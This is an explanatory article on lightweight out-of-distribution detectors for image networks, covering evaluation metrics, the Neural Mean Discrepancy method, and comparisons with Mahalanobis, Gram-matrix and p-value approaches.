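# Small trained detectors for out-of-distribution inputs, and how they learn from few examples and generalise

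## What is an out-of-distribution detector, and how is one scored?

An out-of-distribution detector is an add-on to a trained machine-learning model. For each input, it computes a number that estimates how different the input is from the training data. If the number passes a threshold, the system can hand the case to a person or switch to a safer fallback. Detectors are needed because a neural network returns an answer for any input of the right shape, even one unlike its training data. Some detectors are large models, but others are as small as a logistic regression or a neural network of a few layers. These small detectors take numbers from inside the main network as input and don't change its weights.

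### A confident wrong answer

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. A classifier trained on it can only answer with one of these classes, so it assigns one even to a photograph of a house number, often with high confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, measured this on an ordinary image network that misclassified 8.87% of CIFAR-10 test photographs. The network's average confidence in its top answer was 94.9% on all the test photographs, 80.0% on house numbers and 82.5% on smoothed random noise.

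The confidence figure comes from the network's last step, the softmax. The network computes one raw score per class, and the softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 100%. Only the gaps between the raw scores matter. With ten classes, a top score that leads each of the others by 5 gives a confidence of about 94%, whatever the picture shows. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, report that their classifier of handwritten digits had a mean confidence of 91% on random noise. They attribute this partly to how fast the exponential grows.

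Hein and colleagues also proved a stronger result about ReLU networks, the common kind that replace negative intermediate values with zero. Under a mild condition, multiplying almost any input by a large enough constant pushes the confidence in some class as close to 100% as one likes. Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem does not apply directly to real images, and the measured 80.0% is better evidence for those. Still, Hein and colleagues concluded that no method that uses only the classifier's output can identify such inputs, which is one reason to look inside the network.

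Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a classifier's top confidence, though misleading when taken at face value, tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Ranking inputs by this confidence can therefore help detect unfamiliar ones, and it has been the baseline for other detectors ever since.

### In-distribution and out-of-distribution data

Data are in-distribution (ID) for a network if they come from the same distribution as its training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Whether an image is OOD therefore depends on the network. A photograph of a sedan is ID for a network trained on CIFAR-10 but OOD for one trained on CIFAR-100, which has no class for cars. The boundary can be unclear when the differences are smaller. For a network trained on cats and dogs, Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, counts breeds missing from the training set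 as OOD too. Researchers mostly avoid this problem by taking one whole dataset as ID and using other datasets that share no categories with it as OOD, which *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for comparing detectors, describes as common practice.

A few datasets recur in this work, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, but divides them into 100 narrower classes, such as beaver, tulip and streetcar. Both are drawn from the 80 million tiny images dataset. Krizhevsky notes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, the page that distributes both, that neither the "automobile" nor the "truck" class in CIFAR-10 includes pickup trucks. CIFAR-100 does have a pickup truck class, so a detector that treats CIFAR-10 as in-distribution should flag every image in that class.

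In *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Netzer, Wang and colleagues (2011) assembled SVHN, a set of over 600,000 house-number digits from street-level photographs. Its test set has 26,032 images, according to *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Textures has 5,640 real-world pictures of surfaces and patterns in 47 categories, according to *Neuron Activation Coverage* (2023). LSUN's test set has 10,000 images of scenes. These are larger than CIFAR images, so Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) made two versions in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, one by cutting a 32-by-32 patch out of each image and one by shrinking the whole image. One version is harder to detect than the other, so it matters which one a paper used.

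Near-OOD data closely resemble the training data, while far-OOD data hardly resemble them. In *OpenOOD*, the near sets differ from the ID data only in what the pictures show, while the far sets also differ plainly in visual style. For a CIFAR-10 network, CIFAR-100 is near, and SVHN and Textures are far. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) and *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) group these three datasets the same way. LSUN is in neither group there, though Places365, another collection of scenes, is among the far sets. A shift type is one kind of OOD data, such as a single outside dataset, type of image corruption, or method of attack.

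Valdenegro-Toro points out that OOD detection and OOD generalisation have different aims. If a network trained on photographs of dogs is given a drawing of a dog, a detector should flag the drawing as unfamiliar, while generalisation means that the classifier still labels it "dog".

### Layers, channels and two small classifiers

An image network is a stack of layers, each turning one set of numbers into another. Most of the image results come from convolutional networks, in which a layer holds many small learned filters. Each filter slides across the layer's input and computes a weighted sum at every position. The resulting grid of numbers is called a channel, and each number in it is an activation. Early layers mostly carry low-level visual detail, and deep layers carry more of what the picture is about. A feature statistic is a summary of activations, such as the mean of one channel over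 all its positions. A network with thousands of channels yields thousands of these means for each image, and a small detector takes a list like this as its input.

Logistic regression is the simplest way to turn the list into a verdict. It multiplies each statistic z by its own weight w, adds the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total t into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function:

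t = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of 3 gives about 0.95. Training adjusts the weights until in-distribution examples score near 0 and out-of-distribution examples score near 1. Each statistic has one fixed weight, so a channel's effect on the total doesn't depend on the other channels' values.

A multilayer perceptron removes that restriction. It computes many weighted sums, sets the negative ones to zero, and feeds the results into another round of weighted sums. It can therefore represent a rule such as "a high value in this channel is suspicious only when that other channel is low", but it has more weights to fit. *Neural Mean Discrepancy for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2021) trains a perceptron with three layers of weights.

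### Scoring a detector

A detector assigns each input a score and flags the input as OOD if the score reaches a threshold. Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector, as Hendrycks and Gimpel explain, because one class may be far more common than the other. If one input in a hundred is OOD, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

They used AUROC instead, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms as the threshold moves. The area under it is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input, with ties counted as one half, as *In or Out?* (2023) explains. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. Many papers give high scores to ID inputs instead, but reversing both the scores and the labels leaves the AUROC unchanged.

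An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose five ID images score 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60, and five OOD images score as follows.

| OOD score | ID scores below it | Above a threshold just over 0.60? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | no |
| 0.55 | 4 | no |
| 0.70 | 5 | yes |
| 0.80 | 5 | yes |
| 0.95 | 5 | yes |

There are 25 ways to pair an OOD image with an ID image. The OOD image has the higher score in 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 22 of them, so the AUROC is 22/25, or 88%.

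The second common measure, TNR95, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches when the threshold is set to let 95% of ID inputs pass without an alarm. TNR stands for "true negative rate", since this literature usually treats ID as the positive class. Some papers instead report the share missed, called FPR95, which is 100% minus TNR95. The example has only five ID scores, so letting at least 95% through means letting all five through, and the threshold has to sit just above 0.60. Three of the five OOD images score above it, so TNR95 is 60%.

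Suppose the highest-scoring ID image had scored 0.90 instead of 0.60. The AUROC would fall from 88% to 80%, while TNR95 would fall from 60% to 20%, because that one odd but legitimate image raises the threshold. In a real test set of thousands of images, one such image would not matter, but a cluster of them would have the same effect.

Measured results show the same gap between AUROC and TNR95. When Hein and colleagues used top confidence to tell house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs, the AUROC was 85.0%, but the TNR95 was only 21.7%. At a threshold that let 95% of the CIFAR-10 photographs pass, the detector missed nearly four in five house numbers. In *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017), a new way of training the classifier raised TNR95 on LSUN images from 14.0% to 39.1% with CIFAR-10 as ID, and from 46.3% to 98.9% with SVHN as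 ID.

Near-OOD data are usually the harder test. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) report in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the best earlier AUROC was close to 99% against SVHN but only around 85% against CIFAR-10. They also tried to tell CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images by eye, and reached about 96%. But how far away a dataset is depends partly on what the detector measures. For the network that Hein and colleagues tested, top confidence separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 about as well as it separated SVHN from CIFAR-10, with AUROCs of 85.6% and 85.0%.

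Neither measure reflects how rare OOD inputs are in practice. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and that TNR95 is an excellent 90%. The detector then correctly flags 90 OOD inputs, but it also flags 495 in-distribution inputs by mistake.

### Four assumptions about training data

A learned detector needs both in-distribution and OOD examples. The OOD examples are harder to supply, because the detector is meant to catch inputs nobody anticipated. Dong and colleagues' method compares each channel's mean activation on an input with its mean on the training data. They tested their detectors under four assumptions about which data are available.

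With full access, the detector trains on plenty of ID and OOD examples, and the OOD test images come from the same dataset as the OOD training examples. The few-shot setting provides only 25 ID and 25 OOD examples in total. Dong and colleagues cite privacy as one reason to study this setting, because a data owner may be willing to release only a few samples. In the zero-shot setting there are no real OOD examples, but the detector can train on synthetic outliers, which Dong and colleagues made by cutting ID images into blocks and shuffling the blocks. In the transfer setting, the detector trains on one shift type and is tested on others. For example, Dong and colleagues trained with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set and tested on SVHN, Textures and cropped LSUN.

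A high score means something different in each case. Under full access, a detector that has only learned what house numbers look like will score very well on more house numbers. That is useful to someone who expects house numbers, but it is weak evidence that the detector would catch images from a blurred lens or a new kind of vehicle. Liang and colleagues observed that there are infinitely many possible OOD examples, so no training set can cover them all. When nobody knows what the next shift will be, the transfer score is the relevant one for deciding whether to rely on a detector. The zero-shot score is similar, because the detector has to apply what it learned from scrambled pictures to real ones.

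Valdenegro-Toro argues that a classifier trained to separate ID from OOD data will probably do very well on the datasets it was trained on but miss other kinds of OOD data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* therefore recommends the approach only where the OOD data are "well known and expected". The argument relies on the set of possible inputs being open-ended and is not accompanied by an experiment. A transfer test can check it by holding whole datasets out of training and testing the detector on them, although a few widely used image datasets are hardly a random sample of the shifts a deployed system will meet.

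## How is a small detector built on a network's feature statistics?

Neural Mean Discrepancy (NMD), the method of Dong and colleagues, needs one ordinary run of the frozen network per image. For ResNet-34, a widely used 34-layer image classifier, this run yields about 8,000 differences between channel means. A logistic regression or a small perceptron then turns these differences into a score.

### From an image to a list of differences

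The image goes through the network just as it would for classification. Each channel c in layer l produces a grid of activations with d rows and d columns. If a(m, n) is the activation in row m and column n, the channel's entry in the list is

NMD(l, c) = (1/d²) · Σ a(m, n) − μ(l, c)

The sum covers all d² positions, and μ(l, c) is the channel's mean activation over every position of every training image. For a batch, the first term also averages over the images, but Dong and colleagues' trained detectors work on one image at a time. The NMD vector consists of the entries from all channels in all layers, joined end to end.

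The training mean μ often costs nothing to obtain. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep activations on a steady scale by subtracting each channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. During training the layer takes these figures from the current batch of images, and it also keeps a running average for later use, typically by this rule:

running mean ← 0.99 × running mean + 0.01 × batch mean

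Dong and colleagues read the stored value out of the finished network and use it as an approximation of μ. Under the update rule, the last 300 batches account for about 95% of the stored value. This helps the approximation, because the earliest batches went through a network whose weights were still far from final.

Take an invented network with only three channels, each producing a 2-by-2 grid.

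| Channel | Activations on the image | Mean on the image | Mean on the training data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.0, 0.0, 2.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.0, 0.0, 3.2, 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The NMD vector is (0.1, −0.6, 0.5). Suppose a trained logistic regression has the weights 0.5, −2 and 3 and the constant −1.5. The total is −1.5 + 0.05 + 1.2 + 1.5 = 1.25, which the sigmoid turns into a score of 0.78. Because channel 2 has a negative weight, activity below its training mean raises the OOD score. If that channel had been 0.6 above its mean instead of 0.6 below, the score would have been 0.24.

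Averaging also discards how the responses vary within a channel. Channel 3 has one strong response and three zeros, but four responses of 0.8 would have given the same entry.

### Why a difference of means can reveal a shift

Dong and colleagues derive NMD from a family of distances between distributions that statisticians call integral probability metrics. To compute one, take a function that turns each example into a number, average it over both sets of examples, and subtract. The share of blue pixels, for instance, would separate beach photographs from forest photographs. A single function may miss the difference, so the metric searches a whole class of functions φ for the one with the largest gap:

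distance(Q, P) = largest value, over all φ, of (mean of φ over Q − mean of φ over P)

The φ that the search selects is called the "witness function". Dong and colleagues say that tests of this kind usually need at least 50 examples and at least 1,000 rounds of computation for a single batch. To avoid this search, they use each channel of the trained network as a ready-made witness function, since a channel already turns images into numbers and training has tuned it to features of the ID data.

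Because NMD skips the search, it loses the guarantee that an integral probability metric with a rich enough class of functions is zero only if the two distributions are the same. An NMD vector can be zero for an image unlike anything in the training set, if every channel's mean happens to be at its usual level. The theory therefore motivates NMD but doesn't guarantee that it works, so the case for it has to come from experiments. When Dong and colleagues replaced the trained ResNet-34 with one that had random weights, the channel means could no longer pick out OOD batches, even with eight images in each. This suggests that the architecture isn't enough without learned filters.

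A single image is too small a sample to describe a distribution. Dong and colleagues argue that each activation responds to one patch of the image, so averaging over the grid of activations resembles averaging over many small images. The analogy is loose because the patches overlap and come from the same picture. A 32-by-32 grid therefore provides much less evidence than 1,024 separate photographs.

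Still, the shortcut seems to lose little in practice. On a network with four convolutional layers, a logistic regression on the NMD vector separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 99.9%. The best of three scores based on kernels, which measure similarity between examples, reached 84.9%. The logistic regression had an advantage because it trains on OOD examples, whereas the kernel scores compare a test image only with ID examples.

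### Networks without batch normalisation

VGG-19 is an older convolutional network, and the version Dong and colleagues used has no batch normalisation. They ran the training set through it once to compute μ, and took channel means from its 16 convolutional layers, leaving out the three fully connected layers at the end.

A Vision Transformer needs a little more adjustment. It cuts the image into patches, and at every layer it represents each patch by a list of numbers. Its normalisation layers rescale each image separately, so they store no running average over the training data. Dong and colleagues average each number over all p patches:

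mean(l, j) = (1/p) · Σ Z(i, j)

Here Z(i, j) is the j-th number in the list for patch i at layer l. Patches correspond to grid positions, and the numbers in each list correspond to channels. The remaining steps are the same.

Dong and colleagues also applied NMD to a ResNet-34 trained with MoCo, a method that learns from images without class labels. NMD doesn't use the network's predictions, so the network needn't be a classifier.

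### The two detectors and their cost

The logistic regression has one weight per channel, so it has about 8,000 parameters and needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per image, compared with about 20 million parameters and 2 billion operations for ResNet-34. Dong and colleagues fit the regression with the default settings of scikit-learn, a standard software library.

The perceptron uses dropout after the second of its three layers. Dropout sets a random selection of values to zero at each training step, so the detector can't rely too heavily on any few of them. Dong and colleagues found the perceptron slightly more accurate than the regression but more prone to overfitting when examples are scarce. It overfits more because of its size. A first layer of 100 units, for example, would need 800,000 weights to read 8,000 channels.

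Training the perceptron to tell CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 took 94 seconds on one GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. Retraining the whole network with outlier exposure took 560 seconds. With NMD, classifying and scoring an image took 7.54 ms, about 12% longer than the 6.72 ms the plain ResNet-34 took to classify it. The network retrained with outlier exposure also took 6.72 ms, because it needs no separate detector. But NMD doesn't change the classifier's predictions, which matters if someone has already tested and approved that classifier.

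### Thousands of raw statistics or one score per layer

Logistic regression on channel statistics is older than NMD. Quintanilha and colleagues proposed it in *Detecting out-of-distribution samples using low-order deep features statistics* (2018), a submission to ICLR 2019 that Dong and colleagues do not cite. According to Sastry and Oore's *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (2019), the detector used the means and standard deviations of various channels and did about as well as the best method of the time. Begon and Geurts, in *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning*, credit the same work with proposing batch-normalisation features for OOD detection.

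With a trained logistic regression, NMD is in effect the part of Quintanilha and colleagues' detector that uses means, with a theoretical motivation and wider testing. Subtracting the training mean does not change what the regression can compute, because the constant b can absorb it. In the three-channel example, the same weights applied to the raw means 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 give 0.65, and changing the constant from −1.5 to 0.6 brings the total back to 1.25. The subtraction does matter for an averaging rule, which needs zero to mean "normal".

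*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proposed the best method of the time. That method also reduces each channel to its mean, but it then combines all the means in a layer into a single distance before passing it to a detector.

For each class, Lee and colleagues compute the average list of channel means, μ_c, from the training images. They also compute one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which records how much each channel varies and which channels vary together. For a new image with the list f, the squared Mahalanobis distance to class c is

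D² = (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

If the channels varied independently, this would mean dividing each squared difference by the channel's variance and adding the results. A difference of 0.6 would contribute 9 for a channel with a standard deviation of 0.2, but 1 for a channel with a standard deviation of 0.6. The matrix also gives less weight to differences that normally occur together. The layer's score is the negative of the distance to the nearest class, so familiar images score high.

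Lee and colleagues repeat this at the end of every block of layers, which gives a handful of scores per image. A logistic regression then learns a weight for each score from a validation set of 1,000 in-distribution and 1,000 out-of-distribution images, with weights near zero for layers that don't help.

For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, the last layer's distance alone gave a TNR95 of 54.5%, and a weighted combination of distances from several layers raised it to 91.5%. Nudging every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the score raised the TNR95 further, to 96.4%, because the nudge tends to increase the scores of ID images more. This step requires extra passes through the network and inputs that can change by tiny amounts, which rules out words. Sastry and Oore consider it an advantage of Quintanilha and colleagues' detector that it works without this step.

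| | Dong and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the logistic regression | about 8,000 channel differences on ResNet-34 | a handful of layer scores |
| Fitted on ID data alone | one mean per channel | class means and a covariance matrix per layer |
| Fitted with OOD examples | one weight per channel | one weight per layer score |
| Class labels needed | no | yes |
| Time per image on ResNet-34 | 7.54 ms (perceptron) | 25.7 ms |

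The designs differ in how much they learn from OOD examples. Lee and colleagues fit most of their detector to ID data, which are plentiful, and use OOD examples to set only a few weights. But a layer score doesn't record which channels were unusual, or in which direction. The NMD vector keeps that information, and the detector has to learn from OOD examples how to interpret it. With 8,000 weights and 2,000 training images, many different sets of weights would fit the examples perfectly, and the software chooses among them by favouring small weights by default. The detector can therefore more easily learn quirks of one OOD dataset.

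The covariance matrix requires estimating many values, 131,328 distinct ones for a layer with 512 channels. In *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection*, Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021) tested the Mahalanobis method on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with its settings tuned on adversarial examples instead of real OOD data. It caught only 41.9% of SVHN images at TNR95. They suspect that CIFAR-100 has too few images to estimate such large matrices.

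The gap between the designs is small when real OOD examples are available. Dong and colleagues compared them in this full-access setting, which suits a detector with thousands of adjustable weights, on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100. Logistic regression on the NMD vector had an AUROC of 94.2% against SVHN and 99.9% against cropped LSUN, compared with 92.4% and 98.2% for the Mahalanobis method.

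### Which statistics, and from which layers?

The mean is the simplest summary of a channel, but Dong and colleagues also tried a variance version, which takes the standard deviation of a channel's activations on the image and subtracts its standard deviation on the training data. Batch normalisation also stores a running variance, so this reference value is already available. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the perceptron had an AUROC of 95.4% with means, 95.3% with variances and 95.6% with both. Using both doubles the length of the list for a gain of 0.2 points, so means alone look like a sensible default, at least for this pair of datasets.

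Haroush and colleagues found a larger difference between the mean and the maximum. Their method has no trained detector. It reduces each channel to one number and converts that number to a p-value, which measures how rare a value that high or that low was among training images of the predicted class. The Simes test combines the p-values within a layer and gives a low combined p-value even if only a few channels are very unusual. Fisher's test then combines the layers by adding the logarithms of their p-values, so mild oddities in many layers accumulate.

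Across 18 pairings of network, ID data and OOD data, this method averaged a TNR95 of 96.4% with channel maxima and 91.1% with channel means. A trained detector might not gain as much from maxima, since it can already give more weight to the channels whose means are informative.

*Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) uses these statistics from only the last grid of activations before the classifier's final step. It caps each channel's statistic at a fixed limit and adds up the results. It then multiplies an existing OOD score by this total, usually the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of e raised to each class's raw score. The method has no weights to train, but the limit needs tuning, which Hassan and colleagues do on ID images with added noise, a simple kind of synthetic outlier.

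| AUROC, average over OOD datasets | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score alone | 94.2% | 87.1% |
| With channel means | 95.7% | 93.2% |
| With standard deviations | 96.9% | 92.9% |
| With maxima | 97.1% | 92.8% |

Hassan and colleagues found that maxima did best on CIFAR-10, in line with Haroush and colleagues' result, but means did slightly better on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Combining statistics added little to the best single one, much as Dong and colleagues had found with means and variances.

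The papers differ more on which layers to use. Hassan and colleagues report that the totals from earlier layers overlapped heavily between ID and OOD images, so they use only the last layer. But Haroush and colleagues' average TNR95 fell from 96.4% to 64.7% when they kept only the best single layer near the output. In Dong and colleagues' tests, the first five layers of ResNet-34 were enough to reach the best AUROC against SVHN, while every further layer helped against CIFAR-100.

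Differences in how the methods combine channels probably explain much of the conflict. Hassan and colleagues add up all the channels in a layer, so one that is unusually active can cancel one that is unusually quiet. Haroush and colleagues' p-values reflect departures in either direction, and a logistic regression can give each channel its own sign, so an early layer's individual channels can be informative even when their total is not. The test data also matter, because house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in simple edges and colours, which early layers pick up, whereas the OOD sets for ImageNet are mostly ordinary photographs.

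A detector may not need every channel. When Haroush and colleagues kept a random 10% of the channels in each layer, their average TNR95 fell only from 96.4% to 95.2%. If NMD's channels are similarly redundant, a list of about 800 entries might work nearly as well as one of 8,000. A shorter list would also save time. On MobileNet-V2, a network for phones and other small devices, Haroush and colleagues took 11.6 ms to compute the statistics for all convolutional layers, almost as long as the 12.4 ms for the network itself, so the 12% overhead that Dong and colleagues measured does not apply to every network.

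### Treating one image as a batch

*DisCoPatch* (Caetano, Viviers and colleagues, 2025) uses batch normalisation in a separate 25 MB network trained only to detect OOD images, rather than in a frozen network. It pairs this detector with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds image patches and can also generate new ones from random numbers. The detector learns to tell real patches from rebuilt and generated ones, so it needs no real OOD data. Rebuilt patches tend to be blurry and generated ones tend to have the wrong fine detail, which exposes the detector to two common kinds of image damage during training.

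At test time, Caetano and colleagues cut 64 random patches from one image and run them through the detector as a batch. The batch normalisation layers use the mean and variance of those 64 patches instead of the running average from training. The image's score is the average of the patch scores.

NMD uses the same kind of layer in nearly the opposite way. It measures how far an image's channel means lie from the stored ones. A detector that normalises the patches by their own mean removes that difference, so it has to learn from how the patches vary around the image's own average.

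With ImageNet as ID data, DisCoPatch had AUROCs of 95.8% and 94.3% on two near-OOD datasets. For ImageNet photographs with blur, noise and similar corruptions, its AUROC is 97.2% in the results table and 95.5% in the abstract. Caetano and colleagues report that it runs about ten times faster than the other detectors they tested, most of which rely on large image networks. But if a classifier has to run anyway, DisCoPatch adds its whole running time, while NMD reuses the classifier's activations and adds only the averaging and a small detector.

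## When do trained weights beat a simple average?

The NMD vector can produce a score without any trained detector. One simple rule ignores the sign of each entry and averages over all n channels:

score = (1/n) · Σ |NMD(l, c)|

For the three-channel vector (0.1, −0.6, 0.5), the score is the mean absolute value, (0.1 + 0.6 + 0.5)/3 = 0.4. Every channel has the same weight, so this averaging rule needs no OOD examples. It works very well on small batches of images but much less well on single images. For single images, trained weights can do far better if the OOD examples used for training resemble the inputs the detector will receive.

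### From four images to one

*Lightweight Detection of Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Samples via Channel Mean Discrepancy* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2021) is an earlier version of the NMD paper and tests the rule on adversarial images. These are ordinary photographs with tiny changes chosen to make the classifier give a wrong answer. For a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, the rule had an AUROC of 99.3% on batches of four images but only 82.1% on single images.

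A logistic regression had an AUROC of 99.9% on single images from the same type of attack. In this version of the method, its input was also the list of magnitudes, so the improvement came from the weights and not from extra information about direction. The regression had an advantage because it had trained on 2,000 ordinary images and their attacked versions from the same attack. However, the test was slightly harder because some of the normal images had harmless random noise.

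Dong and colleagues report an AUROC of 99.9% for the averaging rule on batches of four images, with house numbers (SVHN) as the OOD data. Their single-image comparison uses attacked photographs, and the gap could be larger or smaller for an outside dataset such as SVHN. Each batch also has to contain only normal or only OOD images, whereas a deployed system usually has to judge each input separately.

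### A toy model of the difference

Suppose a network has 8,000 channels. On normal images, each NMD entry varies independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. On OOD images, 80 of the entries vary around 0.5 instead, and the other 7,920 still vary around zero.

If a detector's scores follow a bell curve in both groups, then

AUROC = Φ(gap / √(V₁ + V₂))

where gap is the difference between the two average scores, V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the scores in the two groups, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

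The ideal linear detector gives equal positive weights to the 80 shifted channels and zero weight to the rest. If each of those 80 weights is 1, the two groups' mean scores differ by 80 × 0.5 = 40, and the variance is 80 in both groups. The AUROC is Φ(40/√160) = Φ(3.16), or about 99.9%.

The averaging rule does much worse. An unshifted entry has an average magnitude of 0.798, with a variance of 0.363. A shift of 0.5 raises the average magnitude only to 0.896, because it moves many negative entries closer to zero. Summing the magnitudes gives the same AUROC as averaging them and simplifies the arithmetic. The expected sums differ by 80 × 0.098 = 7.8, and their variances are about 2,907 and 2,914. The AUROC is therefore Φ(7.8/76.3) = Φ(0.10), or about 54%, barely better than chance.

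The rule averages magnitudes across all channels, so it ignores the direction of the shifts and includes noise from the 7,920 uninformative channels. Averaging magnitudes over only the 80 shifted channels would give an AUROC of 83%, so ignoring direction accounts for the fall from 99.9% to 83%, and the noise accounts for the rest.

The average does better if more channels shift or if it is taken over a batch of images. Averaging four images halves the noise in each entry, so a shift of 0.5 standard deviations becomes a shift of one.

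| Channels shifted by 0.5 | Ideal weights, one image | Averaging rule, one image | Averaging rule, batch of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 99.9% | 54% | 65% |
| 800 | over 99.9% | 85% | over 99.9% |
| 8,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The middle row resembles the measured rise from 82.1% on single images to 99.3% on batches of four. Other combinations of shift size and channel count would produce similar figures, so the resemblance does not show that a tenth of ResNet-34's channels shift under attack.

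Channels in a real network are also correlated, which limits how much noise an average can remove. Suppose every pair of channels in the model has a correlation of 0.1 and all 8,000 shift by 0.5. The averaging rule's AUROC falls from nearly 100% to about 77%, because the channels tend to rise and fall together on normal images too. Even ideal weights reach only 87%, since the shared noise moves all the channels together, just as the shift does.

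But correlation can help a trained detector when only a few channels shift. With 80 shifted channels and the same correlation of 0.1, ideal weights still give more than 99.9%. The unshifted channels measure the shared noise on each image, and negative weights on them subtract it. The ideal figures assume that these weights are already known, but a detector would have to learn them from examples.

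The 80-channel case is probably extreme for far-OOD data. Haroush and colleagues' untrained method lost only about one point of average TNR95 when they kept a random 10% of channels. In the 80-channel model, the same cut would leave about eight informative channels, and even ideal weights would reach only 84%. The shifts in their tests must have affected many more channels, and an untrained rule works well in that situation.

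### Gram matrices and the importance of scale

The toy model gives every channel the same amount of noise. Real channels differ in scale, so a plain average depends mostly on the ones with the largest fluctuations, whether or not they are informative. Some of the strongest untrained methods correct for this using ID data alone.

Sastry and Oore start with a Gram matrix for each layer, with one entry for each pair of channels. To compute an entry, they multiply the two channels' activations at each position and add up the products, so the entry is large when both channels respond strongly in the same places. They also compute matrices from activations raised to powers of up to 10, which emphasises the strongest responses. They then use the sum of each row instead of the individual entries, which saves time and changes the results by less than half a point.

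For each class, Sastry and Oore record the lowest and highest value of each statistic over the training images that the network assigned to that class. A value on a new image adds nothing to the score if it lies within the range for the predicted class. Otherwise it adds its distance from the nearest limit, divided by the size of that limit. If the range is 2 to 10, for example, a value of 12 adds 0.2 and a value of 1 adds 0.5. The sum over a layer is the layer's deviation. They divide each layer's deviation by its average on held-out in-distribution images, then add up the results.

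The division puts the layers on a common scale. Without it, the average TNR95 (excluding the pairings of CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100) fell from 95.7% to 90.4%. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against shrunken LSUN images, TNR95 fell from 97.0% to 62.4%.

Scale matters even more within a layer. Haroush and colleagues tested a version of the Gram method that added up the raw row sums in each layer before combining the layers. It detected fewer than 1% of house-number images on each of four networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Adding up relative deviations from each channel's usual range instead raised detection to between 50.9% and 97.9%. Across 18 pairings of network, ID data and OOD data, this change raised the average TNR95 from 54.6% to 89.3%. Replacing the Gram matrix with each channel's maximum raised it further, to 91.7%, so most of the benefit came from measuring deviations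 on a suitable scale, not from comparing pairs of channels.

In the adversarial test, the regression scored 99.9% and the averaging rule 82.1%. The averaging rule used unscaled magnitudes, so some of the regression's advantage may have come from correcting for scale, which can be done without OOD examples. A fairer baseline would divide each difference by that channel's standard deviation on normal images before averaging.

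Dong and colleagues compared the Gram method with an NMD perceptron on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. Neither detector used real OOD data, but the perceptron was trained on synthetic outliers.

| AUROC | Gram matrices | NMD perceptron |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Cropped LSUN | 97.8% | 98.8% |
| Textures | 97.5% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.0% | 90.1% |

The untrained method nearly matches the perceptron on far-OOD data but is 11 points behind on CIFAR-100. It is also about 50 times slower, at 0.37 seconds per image.

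The CIFAR-100 gap cannot be attributed to training alone, because the two methods use different statistics as well as different rules. The weights given to different layers seem to explain part of the gap, since dropping the division that equalises the layers raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 to 84.2%. The use of channel pairs is probably not the problem. When Sastry and Oore kept only the entries that pair each channel with itself, the AUROC was 79.7%, about the same as with the whole matrix. Replacing the fixed range, which ignores every value inside its limits, with the distance from the average did not help and gave 76.1%.

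### Combining p-values

P-values are another way to put channels on a common scale. Haroush and colleagues combine them with Simes's test within layers and Fisher's test across layers. For m p-values, Simes's test multiplies the smallest by m, the second smallest by m/2, the third by m/3 and so on, and keeps the lowest result. Fisher's test adds up −2 ln(p) over all the p-values.

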